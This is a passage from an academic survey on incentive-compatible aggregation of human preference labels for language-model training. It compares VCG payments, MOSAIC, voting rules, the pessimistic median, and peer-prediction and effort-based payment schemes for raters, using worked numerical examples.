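which leaves an honest rater with a utility of exactly $U(r)$. A rater with true values $r$ who reports $r'$ gets $U(r')+\pi(r')\cdot(r-r')$. That is the height at $r$ of the line that touches the curve at $r'$, and a convex curve never lies below such a line. So the lie earns at most $U(r)$.

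### MOSAIC

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, use Rochet's payments to combine conflicting preferences over a language model's replies. In their main example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and a music school and an instrument shop would each like a mention. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, has the same objective as RLHF, with the advertisers' total reward in place of the reward model's score. It does not train a model. For each query it works as follows:

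1. A language model $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ generates $M$ candidate replies, $y_1,\dots,y_M$.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate, either directly or through a language model of its own whose probabilities imply the rewards.
3. The mechanism draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to
$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y_j)\Big)$$
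4. It charges each advertiser Rochet's payment for this rule.

The ratio in step 3 corrects for generating replies with a model other than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As $M$ grows, the distribution of the final reply approaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective. But honest reporting is best on average over the final draw for any $M$, because the rule passes Rochet's test for any list of candidates.

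Suppose the candidates are X, Y and Z, the correction ratios are all 1 and $\tau$ is 2 dollars. Ana, Ben and Cy report their usual values.

| Ana's report | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of Z | Ana's expected value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4% | 84% | 11% | 3.93 |
| Claims X is worth 17 | 59% | 36% | 5% | 1.50 |

If the sample had contained only X and Z, the average total value would have been $13.46 instead of $17.29. Ana would still have done best by reporting honestly, because no report could have put Y on the list.

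Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because nobody can compute the best reply, or the best distribution over replies, among all possible replies. This objection holds for VCG over all replies, but not over the sampled ones. The probabilities in step 3 exactly maximise the expected total reward minus a drift penalty, over all lotteries on the $M$ candidates. MOSAIC's payments therefore equal VCG payments for that smaller problem, with the penalty included as before. The paper also subtracts from each advertiser's utility the utility that advertiser would have had with rewards of zero, which amounts to Clarke's rule. MOSAIC is thus another exact search over a fixed range, though the range changes with each query.

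The experiments tested how quickly the replies approach the target. They used 50 queries with 25 random seeds each, or 1,250 runs, with two advertisers per query and Llama-2 7B as the reference model. When the generating model received short descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidates came close to the estimated target, using about as much compute as five ordinary replies. Four candidates from this version did better than 20 from the plain reference model. As a proxy for the target, the researchers measured how probable the reference model's replies are under the reference model itself, because sampling from the true optimum would have required training a model for each case. The paper's general bound on $M$ grows with the square of the number of possible replies, which is astronomically large, so the evidence for the figure of 20 comes from the experiments.

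The poor result without descriptions illustrates a general limit. Selecting from 20 replies can make a response at most 20 times as likely as it was under the generating model. If the raters' ideal answer appears once in 10,000 samples, users will see it at most 0.2 percent of the time.

To use MOSAIC with raters, a developer would fit a reward model to each rater, express the rewards in dollars and run all the reward models at every query. Soumalias and colleagues count $M(L+n+1)$ runs of a language model for $M$ candidate replies of $L$ tokens and $n$ participants. With 20 replies of 500 tokens and 1,000 raters, that is about 30,000 runs, against 500 for an ordinary reply. Simpler reward functions that reuse the generating model's internal representations would reduce the figure to 10,000. The developer could instead train a model to imitate the selected replies, but raters would then care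 about that model's replies, while their payments would be based on a lottery that nobody uses.

### When reports influence the candidates

MOSAIC's guarantee takes the list of candidates as given. But in the version that performed well, advertisers influence the list by supplying the descriptions that steer the generating model. Soumalias and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation and say the descriptions should be accurate and easy to verify. That limits falsehoods, but an advertiser can still choose which true description to submit.

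The payments do not deter this kind of influence and can reward it even when it harms everyone else. Suppose Ana could word her description so that every candidate was a version of X. Ben and Cy would have no alternative on the list, so Clarke's rule would charge her nothing. She would gain 10 dollars instead of 3.93, while the average total would fall from 17.29 dollars to 12. As with Sun and colleagues' saved models, her influence removes the evidence of the others' loss.

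The same thing could happen in repeated rounds of RLHF if the developer samples candidate replies from a model trained on the same raters' earlier labels. One remedy is to divide the raters, using one group's labels to train the generating model and a second group's reports to choose among its replies. Raters in the second group then do best by reporting honestly. But the first group still influences which replies are available without paying for that influence, and its members may have the same reasons to lie.

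### Letting raters test a lie

Nisan and Ronen propose keeping the imperfect algorithm and giving participants a way to improve its result without misreporting their values. In their second-chance mechanism, each participant submits a value report and an appeal, which is a small program that takes everyone's reports and returns a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the actual reports and on the input from each appeal. It then selects the result with the highest total value according to the actual reports and applies the VCG payment formula.

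In the shortlist example, Ana could report her true values and submit an appeal that runs the procedure as though Y were worth 11 dollars to her. The actual reports produce Z, with a total of 14, and her appeal produces Y, with a total of 18. So the developer chooses Y, and Ana gains the same 4 dollars she would have gained by lying.

Appeals also keep raters' exaggerations from interfering with one another. In the earlier search from Z through X to Y, the algorithm reached Y when one rater exaggerated X's value, but not when all three did. If each rater instead submits that exaggeration as an appeal, every appeal leads to Y, and the developer measures Y's value from the raters' honest reports. When everyone is honest, the final result is never worse than the one the algorithm finds without appeals.

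The argument for honesty is that a participant who knows of a useful lie should put it in the appeal, where the mechanism will use it only if it helps. Nisan and Ronen call an action feasibly dominant if the participant knows of no situation in which another action would be better. This is weaker than a dominant strategy because it depends on what the participant knows. A better lie may exist, and a participant who discovered it would no longer have a reason to be honest. The proof also assumes that participants look for weaknesses only in the algorithm. Someone who could predict the other appeals might gain from a false report that makes one of those appeals work better. The time limit on appeals must also be long enough to check the lies that participants have in mind.

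In reward modelling, each appeal would require another training run, so 1,000 raters could require 1,000 extra runs. Few raters could write a useful appeal. The idea suits a handful of organisations better. Nisan and Ronen mention a variant in which participants submit their own algorithms, and a developer could similarly let each organisation submit a finished model. The developer would then release the model with the highest total reported value.

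### Truthfulness on average over other people's values

All these mechanisms aim to make honesty best, or seem best, whatever the others report. Under a weaker condition, which economists call Bayesian incentive compatibility, honesty only has to be best on average over the others' possible values, assuming that they are honest too. This weaker condition makes it possible to convert any algorithm, treated as a black box, into a truthful mechanism with nearly the same average welfare.

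*Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) gives a version that is exactly truthful. The designer must know the distribution from which each participant's values come. For each real participant, the mechanism draws simulated participants from that distribution and runs the algorithm to sample the outcomes their reports would produce. It then assigns the real participant one of these simulated reports, favouring those whose outcomes the participant values more, and passes that report to the algorithm. A matching procedure keeps the distribution of reports unchanged, so replacing one participant's report doesn't affect what the others can expect.

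The mechanism can only sample the outcomes, and errors in estimating their average values would make some lies profitable. The Bernoulli race avoids this estimation. It scales values to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each option as a coin whose chance of heads is its unknown average value. It repeatedly picks a coin at random and flips it until one lands heads, then selects that option. If two options have average values of 0.6 and 0.3, the race selects the first exactly two thirds of the time without estimating either value. The full mechanism uses a refinement that selects options with exponential weights, like those in MOSAIC, and truthful payments exist for this selection rule.

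The conversion's running time grows with the number of points needed to cover the space of possible values. If ten features describe a rater's preferences and each needs ten points, the space needs ten billion points, and every call to the algorithm would be a training run. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019), in *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors*, show that no cleverer conversion avoids the problem in general. They consider a single buyer whose values for $n$ goods are independent and add up, and a designer who must query the algorithm to learn which combinations of goods are available. Any efficient conversion must then reduce average welfare by a factor of about $n^{1/4}$ for some algorithms. This is because the algorithm's violations of monotonicity can be too rare to find with any practical number of queries, and the conversion can guard against them only by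 giving the buyer much less in almost every case.

The developer would also need to know the distribution of raters' values, which is much of what preference labelling is meant to discover. The conversion assumes that raters' values are independent, but raters from one community may share opinions, in which case a rater's own view is evidence of how the others will report.

### One outcome shared by everyone

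A language model that serves all its users is more like a public project than an item sold at auction. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, study a planner who must choose $k$ out of $m$ projects for a whole group. Each participant's values have diminishing returns, so a project adds less when many others have already been chosen. A developer would face a similar problem if it had to choose 100 training examples out of 10,000.

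A planner who ignores incentives can easily guarantee about 63 percent of the best total by adding one project at a time, always the one that raises the total most. With unlimited computing time, VCG would achieve the best total and make honest reporting each person's best strategy. But Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism that is both truthful and computationally efficient can guarantee much more than about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the best total, where $m$ is the number of projects. For 10,000 projects, $1/\sqrt{m}$ is 1 percent, though the theorem describes how the guarantee shrinks as $m$ grows, not its value at any particular size.

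*An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) outlines the proof, which shows that every truthful algorithm for this problem is VCG-based and that VCG-based algorithms cannot approximate the optimum well in a reasonable time. New payment formulas therefore don't help. The paper adds that randomizing the algorithm doesn't help either if honesty must remain the best strategy for every possible result of the draw, at least when the mechanism learns about participants only by asking what particular sets of projects are worth to them.

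Lotteries do help if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (Dughmi, 2011) extends convex rounding to planners who may choose up to $k$ projects. The mechanism optimises a set of probabilities and makes $k$ random draws from them, so it can draw the same project more than once. With 100 draws, each equally likely to pick any of the 100 projects in the ideal set, each project has about a 63 percent chance of selection. The mechanism again guarantees $1-1/e$ of the best total value when participants value projects by how many of their needs are covered, and for a somewhat wider class of valuations.

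This success does not extend to all values with diminishing returns. Dughmi and Vondrák prove that, if the mechanism can only query the values of particular sets, any computationally efficient mechanism that is truthful on average has a guarantee that shrinks as a power of $m$. The result holds even if lying may raise a participant's payoff by a small fixed percentage. It also holds with a single participant who wants exactly what the planner wants, so conflict between participants is not the cause. Truthfulness requires the mechanism to find the best lottery in its range, and any range that always contains a good lottery is too hard to search.

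These theorems concern the worst case over all possible values, and raters who value a model by its average response have a narrower range of values, so the theorems do not prove that a truthful training method must lose as much. They still make it unlikely that a single conversion could make every training procedure truthful with little loss. A developer considering a fixed list of models would have to measure the loss by comparing the best model on the list with one trained on the same labels in the ordinary way. The labels for this comparison should come from people who have no stake in the result.

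## The view that labels should be aggregated without payments

To use VCG payments, a developer must express raters' preferences in dollars, run extra training to compute the charges, and sometimes pay out more than the model is worth to the raters. The developer could avoid all this by combining the labels so that raters gain nothing by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues take this approach because they consider payments often impractical. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing. Neither paper estimates the costs, and billing alone is a weak objection when developers already pay raters wages. The need to express preferences in dollars and the extra training runs are better reasons to look for an alternative.

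### What one liar can do when lying is free

Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences reward lying. They describe each response by a list of features, such as how formal or detailed it is, and assume that a rater's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features. In one example, answer A scores 1/2 on each of two features, and answer B scores 3/4 on the first and zero on the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If the first rater claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's reported total falls to 1/2 and the method picks B, which raises that rater's true value from 1/2 to 3/4. The same lie can also work against a method that maximises the value of the worst-off rater.

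A single liar can also destroy nearly all of the total value. Suppose the developer caps each rater's reported value for an answer at 100 dollars. Ten raters value A at 9.90 dollars each and B at nothing, while an eleventh values B at one cent and A at nothing. If the eleventh rater claims that B is worth 100 dollars, the developer picks B, and the true total falls from 99 dollars to one cent. In the paper's version, the liar claims to care about a feature that nobody values, including the liar. The damage is this large only because the honest raters' values are far below the cap. Clarke's rule would deter the lie by charging the liar 99 dollars for an answer that the liar values at one cent.

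### Why truthfulness can cost most of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, no truthful method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best total value with $k$ raters, no matter how many labels it collects. With 1,000 raters, the guarantee is at most 0.1%.

The proof treats training as an election in which the responses are candidates and the raters are voters. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to deterministic elections in which voters may rank the candidates in any order. If honesty is always best, either the rule always elects the same voter's favourite, or it can never elect more than two of the candidates. The proof gives each rater a value of 1 for their first choice, just under 1 for their second and almost nothing for the rest. Both kinds of rule can then do badly:

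- Suppose the rule always follows rater 1, who ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, which has a total value of about 1, although B has a total of almost $k$.
- Suppose the rule can elect only C or D, but every rater ranks two other responses first and second. The winner is then worth almost nothing to anyone.

Choosing a rater at random and following their preferences does not solve the problem. If every rater has a different first choice but all share the same second choice, that second choice is worth almost $k$ in total, yet the lottery never selects it. The lottery does achieve the $1/k$ share when no values are negative, because each rater has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite.

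The proof is less complete for randomised methods in general. It relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard that requires honesty to be best for every set of values consistent with a ranking, but the proof covers only one set of values per ranking. Randomised methods that depend on how strongly raters feel therefore need a further argument.

The theorem does allow a majority vote between two models that the developer fixes in advance. If those were X and Y, Ben and Cy would outvote Ana and choose Y, the best of the three models. If they were Y and Z, Ben and Cy would choose Z. With VCG payments, the developer could choose from a fixed list of 50 models without giving raters a reason to lie, whereas without payments it can use only two, unless it restricts the preferences raters may have or lets one rater decide.

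An and Du suggest a less demanding remedy, using rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda-like averaging of pooled labels. One option is to choose the response that beats every other in head-to-head votes. With honest labels from Ana, Ben and Cy, the Borda count selects Z, which is worth nothing to Ana. If she falsely labels Y as better than X, Y ties with Z, and a coin toss between them would give her an expected 3.50 dollars. This lie fails under the head-to-head rule because Z still beats both other models by two votes to one. However, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some other lie must benefit a labeler in some other case.

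### Taking the median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the $1/k$ limit by restricting the problem. They assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's labels.
2. Around each fit, mark out a confidence region containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the labels.
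3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median weight for each feature.
4. Score each possible model by its lowest value under any of these medians, and release the model with the highest score.

If the developer knew the weights exactly, the best model would have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Raters would effectively vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. They would gain nothing by lying, because raters on the winning side already have the result they want, and raters on the losing side stay on the same side of the median however much they exaggerate. The election in the $1/k$ proof doesn't satisfy the independence assumption, because making one response more likely makes the others less likely.

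With a limited number of labels, estimation errors can put a weight on the wrong side of zero, which makes some lies profitable. If each rater labels $n$ comparisons and there are $d$ features, the gain from lying is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is larger when rater $i$'s comparisons reveal less about some model that training could produce. Guarantees for learning from existing data usually require the data to be informative only about the best model, but a lie could make training produce any model. The rater cannot influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the comparisons they receive, not on their answers.

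The bound on the loss of average welfare has two parts, again up to constants:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The second part comes from estimating the weights. If the number of raters doubles, each must label about four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing, so the developer needs about eight times as many labels in total. This applies even if all the raters have identical preferences.

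The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and it is too optimistic. According to the proof, the median of many raters' weights approaches their average for any distribution without heavy tails. This is true for symmetric distributions but can fail for skewed ones. Suppose that nine in ten raters have a weight of −1 on some feature and one in ten has a weight of 20. The average is 1.1, so welfare is highest when the model has as much of the feature as possible. But the median is −1 however many raters take part, so the algorithm gives the model as little of the feature as possible. The college admissions assistant described earlier is an example of this.

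The relative loss in accuracy from requiring truthfulness does not always grow with the number of people. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, study a problem in which people report numbers and a planner fits a formula with $d$ coefficients to them. Each person wants the formula's prediction for them to be close to their true number. Ordinary least squares minimises the total squared error but rewards exaggeration. The best deterministic truthful method can have up to $d+1$ times the minimum error, regardless of how many people report. If people care about the absolute size of their own errors, a randomised method can keep the expected error below twice the minimum. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2015 laboratory study in which Perote and colleagues found more misreporting under least squares than under a truthful rule. The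 error guarantees don't carry over directly to raters, who care about a whole model rather than one prediction each.

### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that values are weighted sums of features, but they have raters vote on queries. For each query, the model picks one of two responses with some probability. A rater's value for the model is the average over all queries. The developer records which response each rater prefers but ignores how strongly. To settle each query, it can use any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely and a unanimous vote always wins.

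Raters do best by voting honestly under every such rule, because a false vote can only push the result for a query away from the response they prefer, and it doesn't affect any other query. Majority vote is one such rule. Another is random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen rater, so a response that 70 percent of raters prefer appears 70 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every rater the same average value as this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to keep a separate model for each rater.

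The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out majority voting here, because each query has only two possible responses and the raters' values add up across queries. If a prompt has three or more possible responses, the theorem applies, although random dictatorship is still truthful.

Standard training on pooled labels can amount to the same kind of vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each query is as common in training as it will be in use, and that raters always pick the response they prefer. The fitted model then gives each rater the same average value as answering every query by following the choice of a random rater who labelled it. Under these assumptions, standard training is truthful without payments.

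This result is consistent with Ana's profitable lie under the Borda count because the developer uses the scores differently in the two cases. Ana gained because the developer released only the top-scoring model. Suppose instead that users see each pair of the three answers equally often, and that the model chooses between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Falsely labelling Y as better than X then lowers Ana's average value from 4.56 to 4.22 dollars. If two responses were equally likely at the start, RLHF produces exactly these probabilities when the penalty weight $\tau$ is 1. A smaller $\tau$ pushes the model towards the top-scoring responses, and the truthfulness result no longer applies.

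The condition that raters always pick the response they prefer also matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a slight preference would honestly pick the better response perhaps 60 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a rater always gains by picking it more often. A rater who picks the better response every time gives only true answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues count this as misreporting because they define honesty by the probabilities behind the labels, not by each label separately.

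If all raters exaggerate in this way, their labels show only which response they prefer, and training becomes truthful again. But the developer loses the information that occasional mistakes gave about strength of preference, which in the earlier example could be enough to rank Y first.

The 2025 and 2026 results are therefore compatible, because votes that ignore strength of preference can be truthful and still lose a great deal of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best value, even less than $1/k$. The share can be this low because they measure value relative to choosing responses at random, and some raters can end up worse off than that. The loss is greatest when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way.

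### The measured cost of random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate the typical loss. They fitted feature weights to each participant's answers, then calculated the share of the best possible gain over random choice that a random dictatorship would lose. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20.

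| What people chose between | Share of the gain lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who could receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Groups to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses are far smaller than the worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. The figure for language model responses is the most relevant to preference labelling, and comes from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, with responses reduced to 15 features. The food figure comes from only 19 people. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predicted only 60 percent of the choices held back for testing, compared with 75 percent for language model responses. All four figures assume honest answers, so they measure the loss from using the rule, not how much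 lying it would prevent.

Other truthful rules might lose less than random dictatorship. If raters split 80 to 20 on a query and all feel equally strongly, random dictatorship achieves only 60 percent of the possible gain, because it picks the less popular response a fifth of the time. A majority vote achieves all of it. But majority voting does worse when the minority feels much more strongly, and the researchers did not report its losses on these datasets.

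### Giving more weight to accurate raters

Hao and Duan propose a scheme for developers who retrain a model repeatedly. Each rater states the probability that the first of two responses is better. The developer takes a weighted average of these probabilities, trains the model on the result and later observes which response customers preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error})$$

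where $\alpha$ determines how severely errors count. A rater who believes the probability is 70 percent expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. Honest raters therefore expect to keep more weight.

The scheme assumes that raters want to maximize their total weight over time and do not care what the model learns. A rater who wanted to change the model could answer honestly on prompts they didn't care about, build up weight, and then lie on the prompts that mattered to them. The scheme also treats a rater's preference as a forecast of what customers will prefer. Someone with sincere but unusual tastes would lose influence, so the scheme cannot settle disagreements about values fairly.

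*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the scheme to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors can confirm after a delay. If this check is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\epsilon$. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Many preference labels, such as those about tone, also lack one.

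The paper also shows that two common ways of setting weights encourage lying. One estimates workers' reliability from how well their answers agree with one another, so workers gain by siding with the majority. The other, Hedge, shrinks a worker's weight exponentially with each error, which can reward exaggerated confidence.

The accuracy guarantee is useful only after many rounds. With $N$ workers and $T$ rounds, the total squared error exceeds that of the best worker by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For 100 workers and 100 weekly rounds, or about two years, this bound allows an average excess of 0.46 per round, while always answering "50 percent" would give an error of only 0.25. The simulations did much better than this bound. Among five workers, the most accurate one had over 90 percent of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, the most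 accurate worker's share was close to 80 percent after 2,500 rounds.

### Comparing the losses with those under VCG

For Ana, Ben and Cy, the methods give the following results when everyone is honest and training is exact.

| Method | Model released | Expected total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| VCG over all three models | Y | 18 |
| VCG over a fixed list of X and Z | Z | 14 |
| Majority vote between Y and Z | Z | 14 |
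| Random dictatorship | X one time in three, otherwise Z | 13.33 |

Methods without payments cannot fully use the strength of raters' preferences, so they can lose welfare even when the best model is available, as in the vote between Y and Z. VCG over a fixed list avoids this loss. But votes that record only which response a rater prefers do not have to be converted into dollars.

In real choices about language model responses, random dictatorship lost 26 percent of the possible gain. This suggests that a fixed list of models with VCG payments would do better if its best model achieved more than 74 percent of that gain, provided that the developer could measure raters' values in dollars. No work on either approach has measured that share for a real list of models.

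Imperfect training strengthens the case against payments. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters, a rater could earn an extra 99.90 dollars in VCG payments with one lie that made the developer switch to a slightly better model. Without payments, the same lie would gain the rater only 10 cents. An unpaid rater can gain at most the difference in value to them between their favourite model and the one that honesty would produce. But if the method is not exactly truthful, nothing deters an unpaid rater from telling a lie that gains them a cent and costs everyone else 99 dollars.

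## The view that payments should target effort and judgement instead

VCG payments elicit what a model is worth to a participant. Hired raters usually answer a different question, such as which of two responses is more accurate or better follows a company's guidelines, and they may never use the model they help to train. Critics of VCG can therefore argue that the main risk is that such raters will read the responses carelessly, rather than misstate what they want, and that payments should reward careful judgement.

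Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. The developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees.
- **Evidence.** Raters help to establish something independent of the developer's opinion, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive.
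- **Authority.** Raters decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the wider population. The developer then has a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks they are wrong.

VCG payments fit the last role best, because they treat raters' own values as what the developer should maximise. Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they form a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be guided by them. Most work on RLHF does not distinguish the three roles.

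### What VCG pays a rater with no stake

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cy's values for models X, Y and Z total 12, 18 and 14 dollars. Suppose the developer also hires Dana, who will never use the model, and promises her a flat fee of 12 dollars minus any charge under Clarke's rule. No model is worth anything to her, so her honest report is zero for all three. The developer chooses Y, as it would have without her, and she earns the full 12 dollars.

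Now suppose Dana reads sample responses from all three models and concludes that X is the most accurate. If she expresses this judgement by reporting a value of 10 dollars for X, its total rises to 22 and the developer chooses it. Ana, Ben and Cy together lose 6 dollars of value, so Dana is charged 6 dollars and earns only 6. She could have submitted a row of zeros without reading anything, and no report can earn her more than that.

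The mechanism has elicited Dana's values correctly, but the developer wanted her judgement. If all the raters were like Dana, honest reports would give the developer no basis for choosing a model.

### Checking labels against known answers

A developer can reward careful reading by mixing in gold questions, which are comparisons it has already answered. Suppose one comparison in 20 is a gold question, raters cannot tell which, and each correct gold answer earns $2. If careful raters get 90% right and guessers get 50%, reading carefully raises expected pay by 0.05 × 0.40 × $2, or 4 cents per comparison. A rater who values the extra time at more than 4 cents will guess, unless the developer raises the bonus or asks more gold questions.

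Gold questions work well when raters are meant to apply the developer's judgement to more cases. If the developer wants independent evidence, scoring raters on gold questions can reward them for predicting the developer's opinion instead of reporting their own. Gold questions also need a correct answer, which many questions about tone or helpfulness don't have.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

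Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so it doesn't need known answers. The simplest scheme pays a rater for matching someone else. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) explains that, on a question with two possible answers, this scheme rewards honesty if people always think others are more likely than not to share their view. Someone who knows they hold a minority view has a reason to hide it.

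Suppose raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. They believe that either 40 percent or 10 percent of raters prefer the blunt answer, with equal probability. A rater who prefers it takes this as a sign that the preference is fairly common, and raises the probability of 40 percent to 0.8. They still expect only 34 percent of the others to agree with them. If matching another rater's label pays 1 dollar, they expect 34 cents for an honest label and 66 cents for a false one.

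*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits Miller and colleagues (2005) with peer prediction and Prelec (2004) with the Bayesian truth serum. Miller and colleagues' mechanism can reward honesty in such cases, but the developer must know what raters believe before they read the responses. The truth serum asks raters for this information. Each rater gives an answer and forecasts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

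$$\ln\frac{\text{share of raters who gave it}}{\text{average forecast of that share}}$$

where the average is geometric. A separate score rewards accurate forecasts. If 40 percent of raters turn out to prefer the blunt answer, the average forecast is 26.2 percent and everyone who chose it scores 0.42. Those who chose the gentle answer score −0.20. The table shows what raters expect before they know the true shares, assuming that many others take part and are honest.

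| Rater's true preference | Match pay if honest | Match pay if lying | Truth serum if honest | Truth serum if lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | $0.34 | $0.66 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Gentle answer | $0.78 | $0.22 | 0.02 | −0.33 |

The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. Raters who prefer the blunt answer expect it to be more popular than the average forecast, so they do best by reporting that preference. But the developer needs a forecast from every rater and many labels for the same comparison, and in practice most comparisons get only one label.

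### Payments designed for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a scheme that needs neither forecasts nor repeated labels. Suppose rater 1 compares responses A and B. The developer finds a rater 2 who compared a third response, C, with B, and a rater 3 who compared C with A. Write $s_1=1$ if rater 1 prefers A and −1 if they prefer B. Similarly, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 1 if raters 2 and 3 prefer C and −1 if they don't. Rater 1 receives

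$$s_1s_2-s_1s_3$$

If C beats B but loses to A, rater 1 earns 2 dollars for choosing A and loses 2 dollars for choosing B. If C wins or loses both comparisons, rater 1 gets nothing whichever they choose. Honesty pays on average because a rater who finds A better than B has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak, and so should expect C to do better against B than against A.

To see how this rewards effort, suppose all quality rankings of the three responses are equally likely and careful raters identify the better of two responses 90 percent of the time. A careful, honest rater can then expect about 43 cents per comparison if the other raters are also careful and honest. Tossing a coin earns nothing on average, and deliberately reversing every label loses about 43 cents. Reading the responses is therefore worthwhile if it costs the rater less than 43 cents, and the developer can scale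 up the payments if it costs more. Adding a fixed 2 dollars to every payment would ensure that nobody owed money.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, calculating what each person would have earned on average over 100 random sets of comparisons. More than 75 percent would have earned a positive amount with their actual rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody was responding to these payments when they ranked the sushi, so the test shows that the rule can distinguish real answers from random ones, but not how people would behave under it.

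The main test also used deliberately similar raters, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan. This matters because the theory assumes any rater's answer is equally informative about everyone else's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption may fail when opinions are polarised, although extra tests with more varied groups still favoured honesty.

Scoring labelers against each other can reward a dishonest label. Ana prefers X to Z, but Ben and Cy both rank Z first, Y second and X last. If the developer asks Ana to compare X with Z and scores her answer against Ben's and Cy's comparisons with Y, she loses 2 dollars for the honest label and earns 2 dollars for claiming to prefer Z.

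*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, in which raters rank several responses at once. A rater is paid for every pair they order the same way as another rater and loses the same amount for every pair they order differently. Simple agreement works here under two main conditions. Before reading, raters must have no reason to expect one response to be better than another, which rules out the example with the blunt and gentle answers. Each rater must also be more likely to perceive the true order of any two responses than the reverse, though some raters may be more accurate than others. Under these conditions, if the other raters are honest, an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as a false one. This helps when raters care about more than their average pay, for example because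 they need a minimum score to be rehired.

Under all these schemes, unlike exact VCG, honesty is best only if the other raters are honest too. Raters may also need time to learn that honesty earns them more. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) study participants who adjust their behaviour in response to past payments. They prove that a wide class of such learners converges on honesty for questions with two answers under an earlier peer prediction mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh.

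Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model effort and honesty together in pairwise labelling. Their raters choose how hard to work and whether to report what they find, and the model follows the usual assumptions of reward modelling. They define three properties a payment scheme should have. One rules out equilibria in which raters answer without informing themselves, another is a form of the condition that honesty is best when others are honest, and the third concerns incentives for effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but they only hope to prove that it has all three.

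### When an AI assistant is nearly always right

Many labelling platforms now show raters an AI-generated label to check or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this can make it extremely expensive to pay for accuracy. If the assistant is wrong with probability $p$ and a rater who exerts effort $e$ catches a share $q(e)$ of its errors, the final label is correct with probability

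$$1-p\,\big(1-q(e)\big)$$

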